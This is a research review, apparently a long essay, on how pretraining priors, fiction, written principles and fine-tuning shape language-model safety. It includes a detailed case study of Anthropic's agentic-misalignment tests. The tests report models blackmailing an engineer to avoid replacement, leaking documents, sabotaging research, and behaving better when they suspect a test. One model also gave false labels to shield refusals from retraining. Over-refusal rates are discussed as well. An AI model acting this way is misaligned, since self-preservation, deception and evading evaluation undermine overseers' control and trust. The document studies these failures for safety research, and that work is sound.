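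Refusal tests could easily miss this kind of damage. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. Refusal is evidently only one part of what makes an assistant safe, and it can remain intact when the other parts fail. Screening the training data is not a complete defence either, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data which passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

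Marks and colleagues conclude that a strict version of the account, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters the model could already simulate, is too strong. Fine-tuned models contain some internal features that their pretrained versions lack, including ones related to refusal. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour where no assistant is speaking. In one test, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between an easy probability puzzle and a plan for mass poisoning. When asked to continue the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the coin land on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. Its pretrained version was close to even over many such pairs of tasks.

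### How much the persona account explains

The term "persona" is loose enough to explain almost anything after the fact. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary generalisation from the training data explains emergent misalignment better than a switch to an evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the bad training data. Prompts further from that average drew less evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

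The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer of each model that gave the best result. It also counts against only the crude version of the persona account, in which the model is equally evil in every context. Marks and colleagues expect different contexts to bring out different characters, so their version allows the evil to vary.

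A second experiment is harder for them to explain. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average, even though the data should imply much the same character in either format. A defender could reply that the odd format makes the data weaker evidence about character, but the theory doesn't predict much if it is compatible with either result.

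Other features of the data that have even less to do with character also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length accounted for most of the effect of a handful of good examples that at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a model can become misaligned from training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666. It is hard to see how the remaining numbers could indicate anything about the character of the model that wrote them.

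Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to measure the prior's contribution directly. They recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before any bad training, and used it to predict how harmless the answer would be afterwards. This explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The prior doesn't explain everything, because the questions on which the same model goes wrong vary with the narrow data it was trained on. The paper also cites a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that models learn broad misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one domain. In terms of the odds above, the prior favours the broader rule, which helps when a model is learning to refuse harmful requests but is dangerous when it is learning to sabotage the user.

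### How early characters form, and how stories shape them

If later training selects among existing characters, a model that has had only pretraining should contain some trace of them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*) looked for such traces in copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. As in the work on harm directions, they compared each copy's activations when it wrote as a character with a given trait to its activations when it wrote as a character with the opposite trait.

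Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens, but they developed at different rates. The direction for evil, which is common online and fairly simple, reached full strength early, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early checkpoints also worked on the finished chat model, where adding them made its answers more evil or more sycophantic. Later training had therefore neither created these traits from nothing nor removed them, though preference tuning did the most to suppress evil and sycophancy. The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

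The researchers acknowledge that nobody has defined "persona" precisely, and what they measured is narrower than a character. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes its text nastier, that shows the model represents nastiness, but not that the assistant uses this representation without the intervention. The early directions were also still very different from their final form.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests which characters an assistant comes to resemble by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving each other advice. In 100 of the stories, somebody insults the adviser, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned assistant did the same in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite user. When those 100 stories were left out of training, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. None of the stories contained AI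 characters or described how an assistant behaves.

In further experiments, helpful characters had one harmless quirk and dismissive characters had another. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. An instruction to be dismissive reversed this preference. The assistant also copied advisers with a Yale or Cambridge mug on the desk more often than otherwise identical advisers from less famous universities (49.6% against 21.7%), although nobody had trained it to do so.

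These results support the idea that characters in text shape the assistant, but they fit the persona selection model less neatly than one might expect. A story about two people is no evidence about who the assistant is, and no familiar character tends to mention bees when told not to do something. The paper explains the effect as a pattern that carries over to situations the model represents similarly, which is close to what Li and colleagues found with distance. Perhaps the effects of training spread to any situation the model represents as similar, and the speaker's character is part of what makes two situations similar.

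The experiments used a high concentration of artificial stories. When the researchers mixed the stories into text more like pretraining data, the preference for similar characters became much weaker, so any one novel probably has a tiny effect in a real training run. Thousands of stories with the same kind of character might have a larger effect.

### Adding values from the start

Minder and colleagues designed Synthetic Persona Pretraining to improve the prior itself. From a sample of 500 billion tokens of text, they selected every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal quantity of harmless ones, together about 10% of the documents. A language model following a written constitution then added a first-person comment to each, reacting to the text up to that point. The comments averaged 53 tokens and lengthened the training text by only 0.55%.

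They compared models that met these comments throughout pretraining, only near the end, or never. One further model trained without the harmful documents. All of them then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, and the researchers tested three things:

- whether the model could pick the one answer in four that complied with the constitution;
- what it chose in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug;
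- how often it gave in to attempts to misuse it.

Comments throughout pretraining improved the first two most. In the dilemmas, models trained this way chose the risky option about 18 points less often than a model without comments. They also put truthfulness and justice first, while all the other models put learning and creativity first. Comments near the end of pretraining had no such effect on the dilemmas, but they did make a model harder to misuse.

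Next, the researchers varied the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. The two value measures barely changed. Resistance to misuse improved sharply with the first safety examples, with little gain beyond a share of about 5%. This is discouraging for developers who rely on labelled refusals, because the labels improved the behaviour they directly targeted but left the model's choices in other situations almost as they were after pretraining.

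Later training also influences values. Even the mixture with no safety examples contained answers written under the constitution, with first-person reflections on values in reply to ordinary requests. When the researchers fine-tuned on conventional answers instead, the advantage in the dilemmas largely disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to the character that pretraining supplied before the model will use that character.

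One of their smaller experiments comes closest to the problem of missing labels. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the models requests to which that article applied. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining still cited the article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. Pretraining partly made up for the missing examples, but citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

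The value scores come from the probabilities that the models gave to fixed options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The scores are therefore a measure of which options the models favour, and only weak evidence of how they would behave. With 3 billion parameters, the models are also far smaller than any leading assistant. The advantage in the dilemmas over a model without comments grew from about 2 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 18 at 3 billion, but the larger model was also trained on five times as much text, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

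Changes in how developers train large models could make the method less effective. Minder and colleagues note that some laboratories now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and nobody has tested whether the added values would survive that much reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training after pretraining could make assistants less like the characters in pretraining text, although they saw no sign of this during 2025.

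### The price of safety pretraining

Safety pretraining means including safety material in pretraining. SafeLM-1.7B, a small model from an earlier project, had more of this material. Its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages to add context and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeLM-1.7B with SmolLM2-1.7B, its conventionally pretrained counterpart. Both models had the same safety fine-tuning and were then trained on school mathematics problems.

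Both models were reasonably safe before training on mathematics. Afterwards, SmolLM2 complied with harmful requests much more often, while SafeLM changed little. But SafeLM was much less useful, averaging only 27.4% on tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. In a separate comparison by Minder and colleagues, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models.

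Safety material may account for only part of the difference in usefulness. SafeLM was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, whereas SmolLM2's developers report about 11 trillion, so SafeLM probably had less chance to learn mathematics or anything else. The refusals also depended on later training. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM's pretrained version on their own conversations, its over-refusal rate fell to 17.3%, but the model also became easier to misuse.

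Most of the drawbacks may be avoidable. Shang and colleagues had SmolLM2 write responses to safety prompts and used SafeLM's predictions to correct them token by token. The corrected model averaged 48.2% on the general tests. Further fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful compliance by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a SmolLM2 that had only the usual safety fine-tuning. A good prior of its own might have made the model more robust, but a developer could apply this method to an existing model without repeating its pretraining.

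### When the prior is bad

A model that falls back on its pretraining prior where labels are missing is only as safe as that prior. Pretraining text contains examples of kindness, but also scammers, propagandists and many fictional machines that turn on their makers. Fine-tuning trains the model early on to treat the assistant as an AI, so Marks and colleagues worry that it will draw on characters such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. When given an opening in which it was about to conceal a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 filled in the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Its later training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. Anthropic has also blamed the prior for its models' use of blackmail in tests, a more serious failure.

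Removing harmful documents from the pretraining data seems to do little to change a model's values. The model that Minder and colleagues trained without such documents had much the same priorities as the one trained on everything. Adding good examples looks more promising. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new stories about admirable AI systems for pretraining. They cite work by Cameron Tice and colleagues in which extra descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, and extra descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. *Story Imprinting* suggests that human characters may also serve as role models, because in its preliminary experiments AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than human ones did.

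The prior is also likely to be better for some missing labels than for others. People have written about fraud and cruelty for thousands of years, mostly against them, so a model with no label for a particular fraud can still draw on a lot of relevant text. Far less text describes how to behave well when someone is about to switch you off, or when you are one of a thousand copies working on the same task. Marks and colleagues point out that traits such as comfort with being shut down or modified are rare in fiction. An AI agent can meet those situations in ordinary work, and it may have neither labels nor a prior for them.

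## A worked case: blackmail in tests of AI agents

In 2025, Anthropic tested what its Claude 4 models would do when a job gave them a motive and an opportunity to do wrong. In the best-known test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's email. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values.

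Anthropic calls this kind of failure agentic misalignment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models from every developer in the tests sometimes did something similar, such as leaking confidential documents to a competitor, although they scored well on ordinary safety tests. The rates don't estimate how often this happens in normal use. Anthropic warned that it had deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), and when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparable in the real world.

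*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of the blackmail and tried to remove it. It is the most detailed public account of a developer finding a gap in its safety data and comparing ways to fill it.

### Three possible causes

The researchers started with three hypotheses about why Claude 4 models chose blackmail:

- Safety training was rewarding it by accident.
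- It was a side effect of some other part of training, such as training for capability.
- Safety training had left a gap, and there the models fell back on their pretrained prior.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats that included no agentic tool use. Such data had been enough when people mostly used the models in a chat window.

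A shorter account of the same work, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, describes a fairly direct test of the first hypothesis. Anthropic put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of its later training, concentrating on the safety data. The rate of misaligned actions fell slightly and soon levelled off, as one would expect if the data had little bearing on the test. If the model had been learning blackmail from that data, the rate should have risen.

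The researchers also varied the AI's name in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the persona account, but the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so a change of character can explain only part of the misbehaviour. The researchers report the name test only for sabotage, and the effect on blackmail could be larger or smaller.

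Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. To check this, they tried to change the model's prior while keeping the later training the same. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of general chat fine-tuning. A second model had only the chat fine-tuning. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

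### Training on near-copies of the test

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios very close to the test. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots, or staged temptations, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI or preventing its own shutdown. They collected answers, had a language model filter out any in which the assistant gave in, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens.

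All of these examples showed an assistant declining a temptation much like those in the tests. Yet the rate of misaligned actions, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. The tests give the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Selecting the examples with the preference model, which scores answers during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model was poor at identifying good conduct in such situations.

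Next, the researchers kept the same kind of scenario but improved the answers. Claude wrote them under instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the fine-tuned model was trained only on the scenarios and the more thoughtful answers. The best version of the instructions cut the rate to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

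Two published examples show how the answers differ. In one from the plain set, an AI that assesses damaged boats learns that staff want it to sabotage a competitor. After a long discussion of its goals and the competitor's poor safety record, it refuses in a sentence or two. In one from the improved set, an AI could falsify records to influence a decision about its own future. It explains why this would be dishonest, criticises the measure its managers are using, and plans to object through the proper channels. The researchers had switched off the models' private reasoning for these datasets, so the "reasons" are explanations in the visible answer.

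### Advice to people with dilemmas of their own

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked much less like the test, so that any improvement would be better evidence that good conduct spreads to other situations. In the "difficult advice" dataset they settled on, a human user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

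One user, for instance, manages cybersecurity for a regional power grid. Automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers have begun to exploit the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number because the decision belongs with people who know the grid and will be accountable for the result. It suggests letting the software take small, reversible steps immediately while still requiring human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage.

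Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot data, a 28-fold saving. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data added | Tokens | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining a honeypot | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining a honeypot, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
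| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, full method | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

The last row comes from an experiment that left out steps used to produce the advice. In the full process, Claude drafted a scenario, revised it to sound more like a real user, and wrote an answer under instructions to follow Claude's constitution. It then reread the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match that part as closely as possible. Leaving out the scenario revision raised the rate only to 2%, a difference that could be chance. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, so the data lost nearly all its benefit.

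The advice is closer to the test than its format suggests. To generate the scenarios, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the fault that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They asked for principles in the constitution that bore on this fault and built the scenarios around them. The dataset therefore targeted the same weakness as the test, though it differed in who faced the dilemma and involved no real actions. The result is good evidence that a principle can carry over from chat to tool use, but weaker evidence that the advice would help with a fault nobody had in mind when writing it.

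### Documents and stories, from a different starting point

In another set of experiments, the researchers tried to teach the constitution itself. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on synthetic documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, that discussed the constitution or were consistent with it. They then did a small amount of general chat fine-tuning. A similar method, model spec midtraining, also uses documents to teach a model its written principles before fine-tuning.

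With a large set of these documents and an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is a rate for blackmail alone, in a model that had received only light fine-tuning, so it can't be compared with the 22% in the table, which is an average over three tests for the finished Claude Sonnet 4. The appearance of 19% in both sets of results is a coincidence. An earlier mixture of over 300 million tokens, with some stories, left the blackmail rate at 25%. The rate kept falling as the set of documents grew, up to the largest size tested, about 350 million tokens.

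Stories let the researchers show a character's motives as well as its actions. One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed an AI with good "mental health", which could set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. In many of them, the AI faced nothing worse than a difficult user. Adding this set to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme mattered, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

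A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different sets of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give better answers to open questions about values, and they did better on the blackmail test. However, these models had usually been trained on more documents, so one improvement may not have caused the other.

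Documents also taught the facts better than chats with the same content. The researchers suggest that a model learns from pretraining to treat documents as information about the world, whereas a chat in which the assistant states new facts might only teach it that the assistant makes things up. Even after training on documents, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully taken on the character they could describe. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same gap.

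### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Reinforcement learning comes after these stages and could in principle undo their effects. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, then one had the general fine-tuning, one was trained on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and one was trained on questions about its values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that started with better behaviour continued to behave better than the others throughout.

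This was a fairly easy test of whether the effect lasts, because the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmlessness. Most of the pressure on a commercial model comes from tasks that reward success at something else, such as coding. Anthropic has applied these methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and after full commercial training those models never used blackmail in the test. That is better evidence that the effect can last, but Anthropic changed many other parts of its training at the same time.

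A separate experiment tested the effect of the format of the reinforcement learning tasks. The original tasks covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request, with few or no developer instructions. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied developer instructions, and left the users' messages unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests when training included these altered tasks.

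*Broadening the training set for alignment* recommended varying details that shouldn't matter, which plausibly helps by stopping a model from associating safe behaviour with plain chats. However, the effect may have been modest. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in their results they describe the improvement as small, though significant. They also changed the tools and the developer instructions together, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

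### A better score and an unchanged audit

Anthropic also tests its models with an automated audit, in which one language model stages a wide range of situations for another and a grader scores the transcripts. Training on honeypots greatly improved scores on the three tests but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit.

This is probably because several rules fit the honeypot examples. A model could learn never to betray the people it works for. It could also learn not to commit sabotage when emails mention its replacement, or to behave well whenever a situation looks staged. All three rules give a perfect score on similar honeypots, but only the first would help much in an unfamiliar situation.

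Training this way also makes the test less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trustworthy model passes 99% of the time and an untrustworthy one passes 33% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that a model is trustworthy. If both kinds of model have trained on near-copies of the test and now pass 99% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it, though they think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular trick.

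Anthropic did train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on honeypots. In about 52,000 runs of the tests, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. But it often wrote that it might be in a test, and did so in more than 80% of runs on a set of 100 honeypots like those in its training.

Anthropic then suppressed internal signals related to this suspicion. On the 100 honeypots, the rate of misaligned actions rose from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, depending on the signal. Suppressing random signals led to no misaligned actions. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the same set was about 11%, so suspicion may account for much of the improvement over that model. It seems to explain much less in other tests. On research sabotage, the rate rose only to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. On framing someone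 for a crime, it stayed at zero.

Sonnet 4.5 also did much better than earlier models in the audit, which seems to conflict with the finding about honeypot training. The experiment added only the honeypots, so other changes to Sonnet 4.5's training could explain its better results. It still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

The perfect scores that followed also need careful interpretation. Anthropic counts Haiku 4.5 as the first Claude model never to use blackmail in the test, but the model had trained on near-copies of that test. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it decided not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5. The model recognised the scenarios as tests so often that the company did not trust the results to represent how it would behave in a real emergency.

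Opus 4.5 was not trained on honeypots, but the share of runs in which it mentioned being tested still rose during training, to about the level of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request also taught it to consider that the request might be a test, so the advice data may have contributed to the problem. When Anthropic suppressed this suspicion in Opus 4.5, some of the interventions increased blackmail slightly, and results on the other two tests did not change. This suggests that most of the improvement was real, but Anthropic no longer uses the three tests as its main evidence on agentic misalignment.

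The original scenarios have probably lost most of their usefulness for testing other developers' models too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It ran each condition only three times and found that the models already refused, which it attributes to how long the scenarios have been public.

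### Missing coverage or poor examples

The honeypot results fit the diagnosis less well than they first appear to. Training on 10,000 examples of agents facing temptation did little to reduce the misbehaviour, while training on advice to human users reduced it a lot. If Claude 4 misbehaved because it had no examples of agents facing temptation, the 10,000 examples should have helped much more than the advice.

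The table nearly separates the two explanations, because it includes weaker and stronger answers in both settings. Better answers cut the rate from 15% to 3% or less with the honeypot examples, and from 19% to 1% with the advice examples. Switching from advice to honeypots lowered the rate only from 19% to 15% with the weaker answers, and left it at about 1% with the best ones. On these figures, the quality of the answers mattered far more than whether the examples covered the right setting.

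The comparison is confounded because the weaker advice already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, whereas the plain honeypot answers came from a model without those instructions. The datasets also differed in size, although some results were similar when the researchers used exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set. Besides adding reasons, the final rewriting may have added information about the constitution or just improved the style.

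A simpler explanation for the weak effect of the plain examples may be that they were typical of what Claude would have written anyway. Sonnet 4 gave in to only about 11% of very similar honeypots. Supervised fine-tuning changes a model little when the model already gives the training answer a high probability, so most of these examples could teach it almost nothing. Someone could test this by training Sonnet 4 on plain refusals, without reasons, for only the scenarios where it had given in.

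Kutasov and colleagues could reply that the coverage lacked a kind of reasoning, and that examples without that reasoning do not fill the gap. Their description of the third hypothesis is loose enough to allow this. But if "coverage" includes the quality of the answers, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the diagnosis.

Capability training may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Training on better answers and stories would reduce blackmail whatever its cause, so the success of that training is weak evidence about the cause. The experiments that tracked models during later training used mostly safety data, which leaves out the coding and agent tasks where a model might learn to pursue a goal by any means. The 65% blackmail rate in a lightly fine-tuned model suggests the tendency was there early, but the fine-tuning transcripts came from one of Anthropic's reinforcement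 learning runs and could have taught the model some habits from that run. A clearer test would be to train a pretrained model on capability tasks alone and measure its blackmail rate during training.

Training can create related behaviour in other models. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b declined to leak confidential documents in a modified version of the tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), two versions of the model trained with reinforcement learning on written rules forwarded the documents to an outside address given the same prompts. These are individual examples, and the report gives no reason to think that Claude's training had the same flaw, but they make the first two hypotheses harder to dismiss in general.

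### Limits, and what later tests found

Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why documents work better than chats, or why reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and other developers may get different results. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. A score of zero covers only the situations in the tests, and Anthropic accepts that its audits can't yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action in some other situation.

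Researchers have since found new failures by searching for them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to judge whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In each transcript, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that Anthropic would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt said that Anthropic would use the "compliant" label for this purpose instead, the model gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

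The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the rates don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The model gave a false answer to defend behaviour it considered right, which is almost the reverse of blackmail for self-preservation. A model that has learned to reason about ethics might be more inclined to do this, though nobody has tested whether the training on reasons contributed. When Lynch and colleagues let the models decline to give a label, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%.

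## Training on principles and traits instead of cases

The advice data that nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's three tests taught Claude how to behave and why. Other methods go further and, instead of adding examples of what to refuse, teach a model the policy behind the examples or reward a general trait such as honesty across many subjects.

### What each approach leaves to the model

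A case is one request and the response the developer wants. A principle is a written rule or value that covers many cases, often with the reason for it. A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour. The developer describes the trait in general terms and rewards it in varied situations.

| What the developer teaches | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | The request for a fake bank email, paired with a refusal | The rule that connects this request to others |
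| Principles with reasons | Don't help to deceive people for money, because it harms them and erodes trust | A judgement about which principles apply, what they require and which matters most when they conflict |
| Traits | Higher rewards for honest answers in medicine, law and business | An idea of what honesty requires in other situations |

Training on principles or traits overlaps with training on cases, because the developer still needs requests to train on. The two differ in how much the model can learn from each request. Training on principles or traits also depends more on pretraining. For example, a model has to understand deception before a sentence about deception can guide it.

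### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known method of teaching principles, which the company used in the safety training of its early reasoning models, such as o1. OpenAI argued that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which wastes data and leaves the refusal boundary in the wrong places. Some earlier methods also started from written principles, but used them only to produce the labels and never gave the model the principles themselves.

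Deliberative alignment has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and adds the relevant part of its policy to the model's instructions. The model reasons about the policy and then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones and deletes the policy from the instructions.
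4. It fine-tunes the model on the prompts, the reasoning and the answers.
5. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model rewards answers that follow the policy.

The model learns the policy because the policy text is removed from the examples before training. If *s* is the policy text, *x* the prompt, *c* the reasoning and *y* the answer, the examples come from p(c, y | s, x), but training raises p(c, y | x). The reasoning refers to the policy, so the model can reproduce that reasoning without *s* only by remembering what the policy contains.

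Labelled categories still determine which part of the policy the model receives in step 2, so a new kind of harm that fits no category would have no specific policy text.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training generalised strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. In its main example, a user disguises a request for help hiding payments from the police. The model identifies the real request, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. But o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned before every answer, so the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy. Reasoning before a refusal helped the Llama models described earlier, even though their guidelines contained little about what is harmful.

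### What later work found

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave some unsafe answers. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had led to an unsafe answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe.

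The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before this training, judging by its token probabilities and internal activity. Choosing the answer whose internal activity differed most from the original model's cut the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This fits the view that models fall back on earlier habits where training hasn't worked. However, safety training mainly teaches a model to refuse, so an answer that complies will tend to resemble the old model's, whatever caused the failure.

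Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ask whether a long policy is the best thing to teach a model. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A rule against writing any cyberattack would block this harmless exercise, whereas a lawyer would look at how similar cases had been decided.

They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 harmful requests. One version of each model learned to reason from detailed safety rules, another from a brief principle with a few illustrative cases, and a third simply to refuse. The table shows how harmful their answers were, from 0 to 100, on two sets of disguised requests:

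| Training | Llama 3, set 1 | Llama 3, set 2 | Deepthought, set 1 | Deepthought, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 38.4 | 16.5 | 69.3 | 40.3 |
| Plain refusals | 32.0 | 8.0 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| Detailed rules | 33.9 | 13.6 | 67.5 | 28.9 |
| Brief principle with cases | 27.5 | 10.6 | 66.0 | 24.6 |

The brief principle with cases beat the detailed rules every time. Plain refusals gave the safest result in three of four columns, but made the models much less helpful with harmless requests. Jin and colleagues think that a long list of rules draws a model's attention to the hazards on the list and away from others. If so, a detailed policy can have the same gaps as a set of labels. Neither study shows that deliberative alignment fails at OpenAI, because larger models may be better at applying long policies, and OpenAI's models learned from their own reasoning instead of another model's.

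### The same cheese, different values

Deliberative alignment teaches the policy during fine-tuning, whereas *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) teaches it earlier. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. The researchers train the model on a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, all written by a language model. They use these documents as ordinary training text, after pretraining but before the model gets any examples of the behaviour they want.

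In their simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. This preference could come from liking affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained it by affordability and another that explained it by American values, and trained one copy on documents about each before this fine-tuning. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

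The odds calculation used earlier for refusal rules shows why this could work. The cheese data fits "prefer what is affordable" and "prefer what is American" equally well, so it can't change the odds between them. If the documents have made the first rule nine times as likely as the second, that ratio stays the same after any amount of cheese data. The fine-tuning shows the model that its preferences follow some rule, and the documents determine which one.

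A simpler explanation is that documents praising American values make a model more pro-American with or without the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two explanations. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the extra effect of combining documents and cheese is

T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

With invented scores of 0.75, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.40, this is 0.15, so the combination improves the score by more than the sum of the two parts' separate gains. If the documents alone produced the whole improvement, it would be about zero.

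Baines and colleagues measured this effect in six models for both American values and affordability. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect was 0.16 for American values but slightly negative for affordability. Documents can therefore steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably at this scale.

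### From chats to agents

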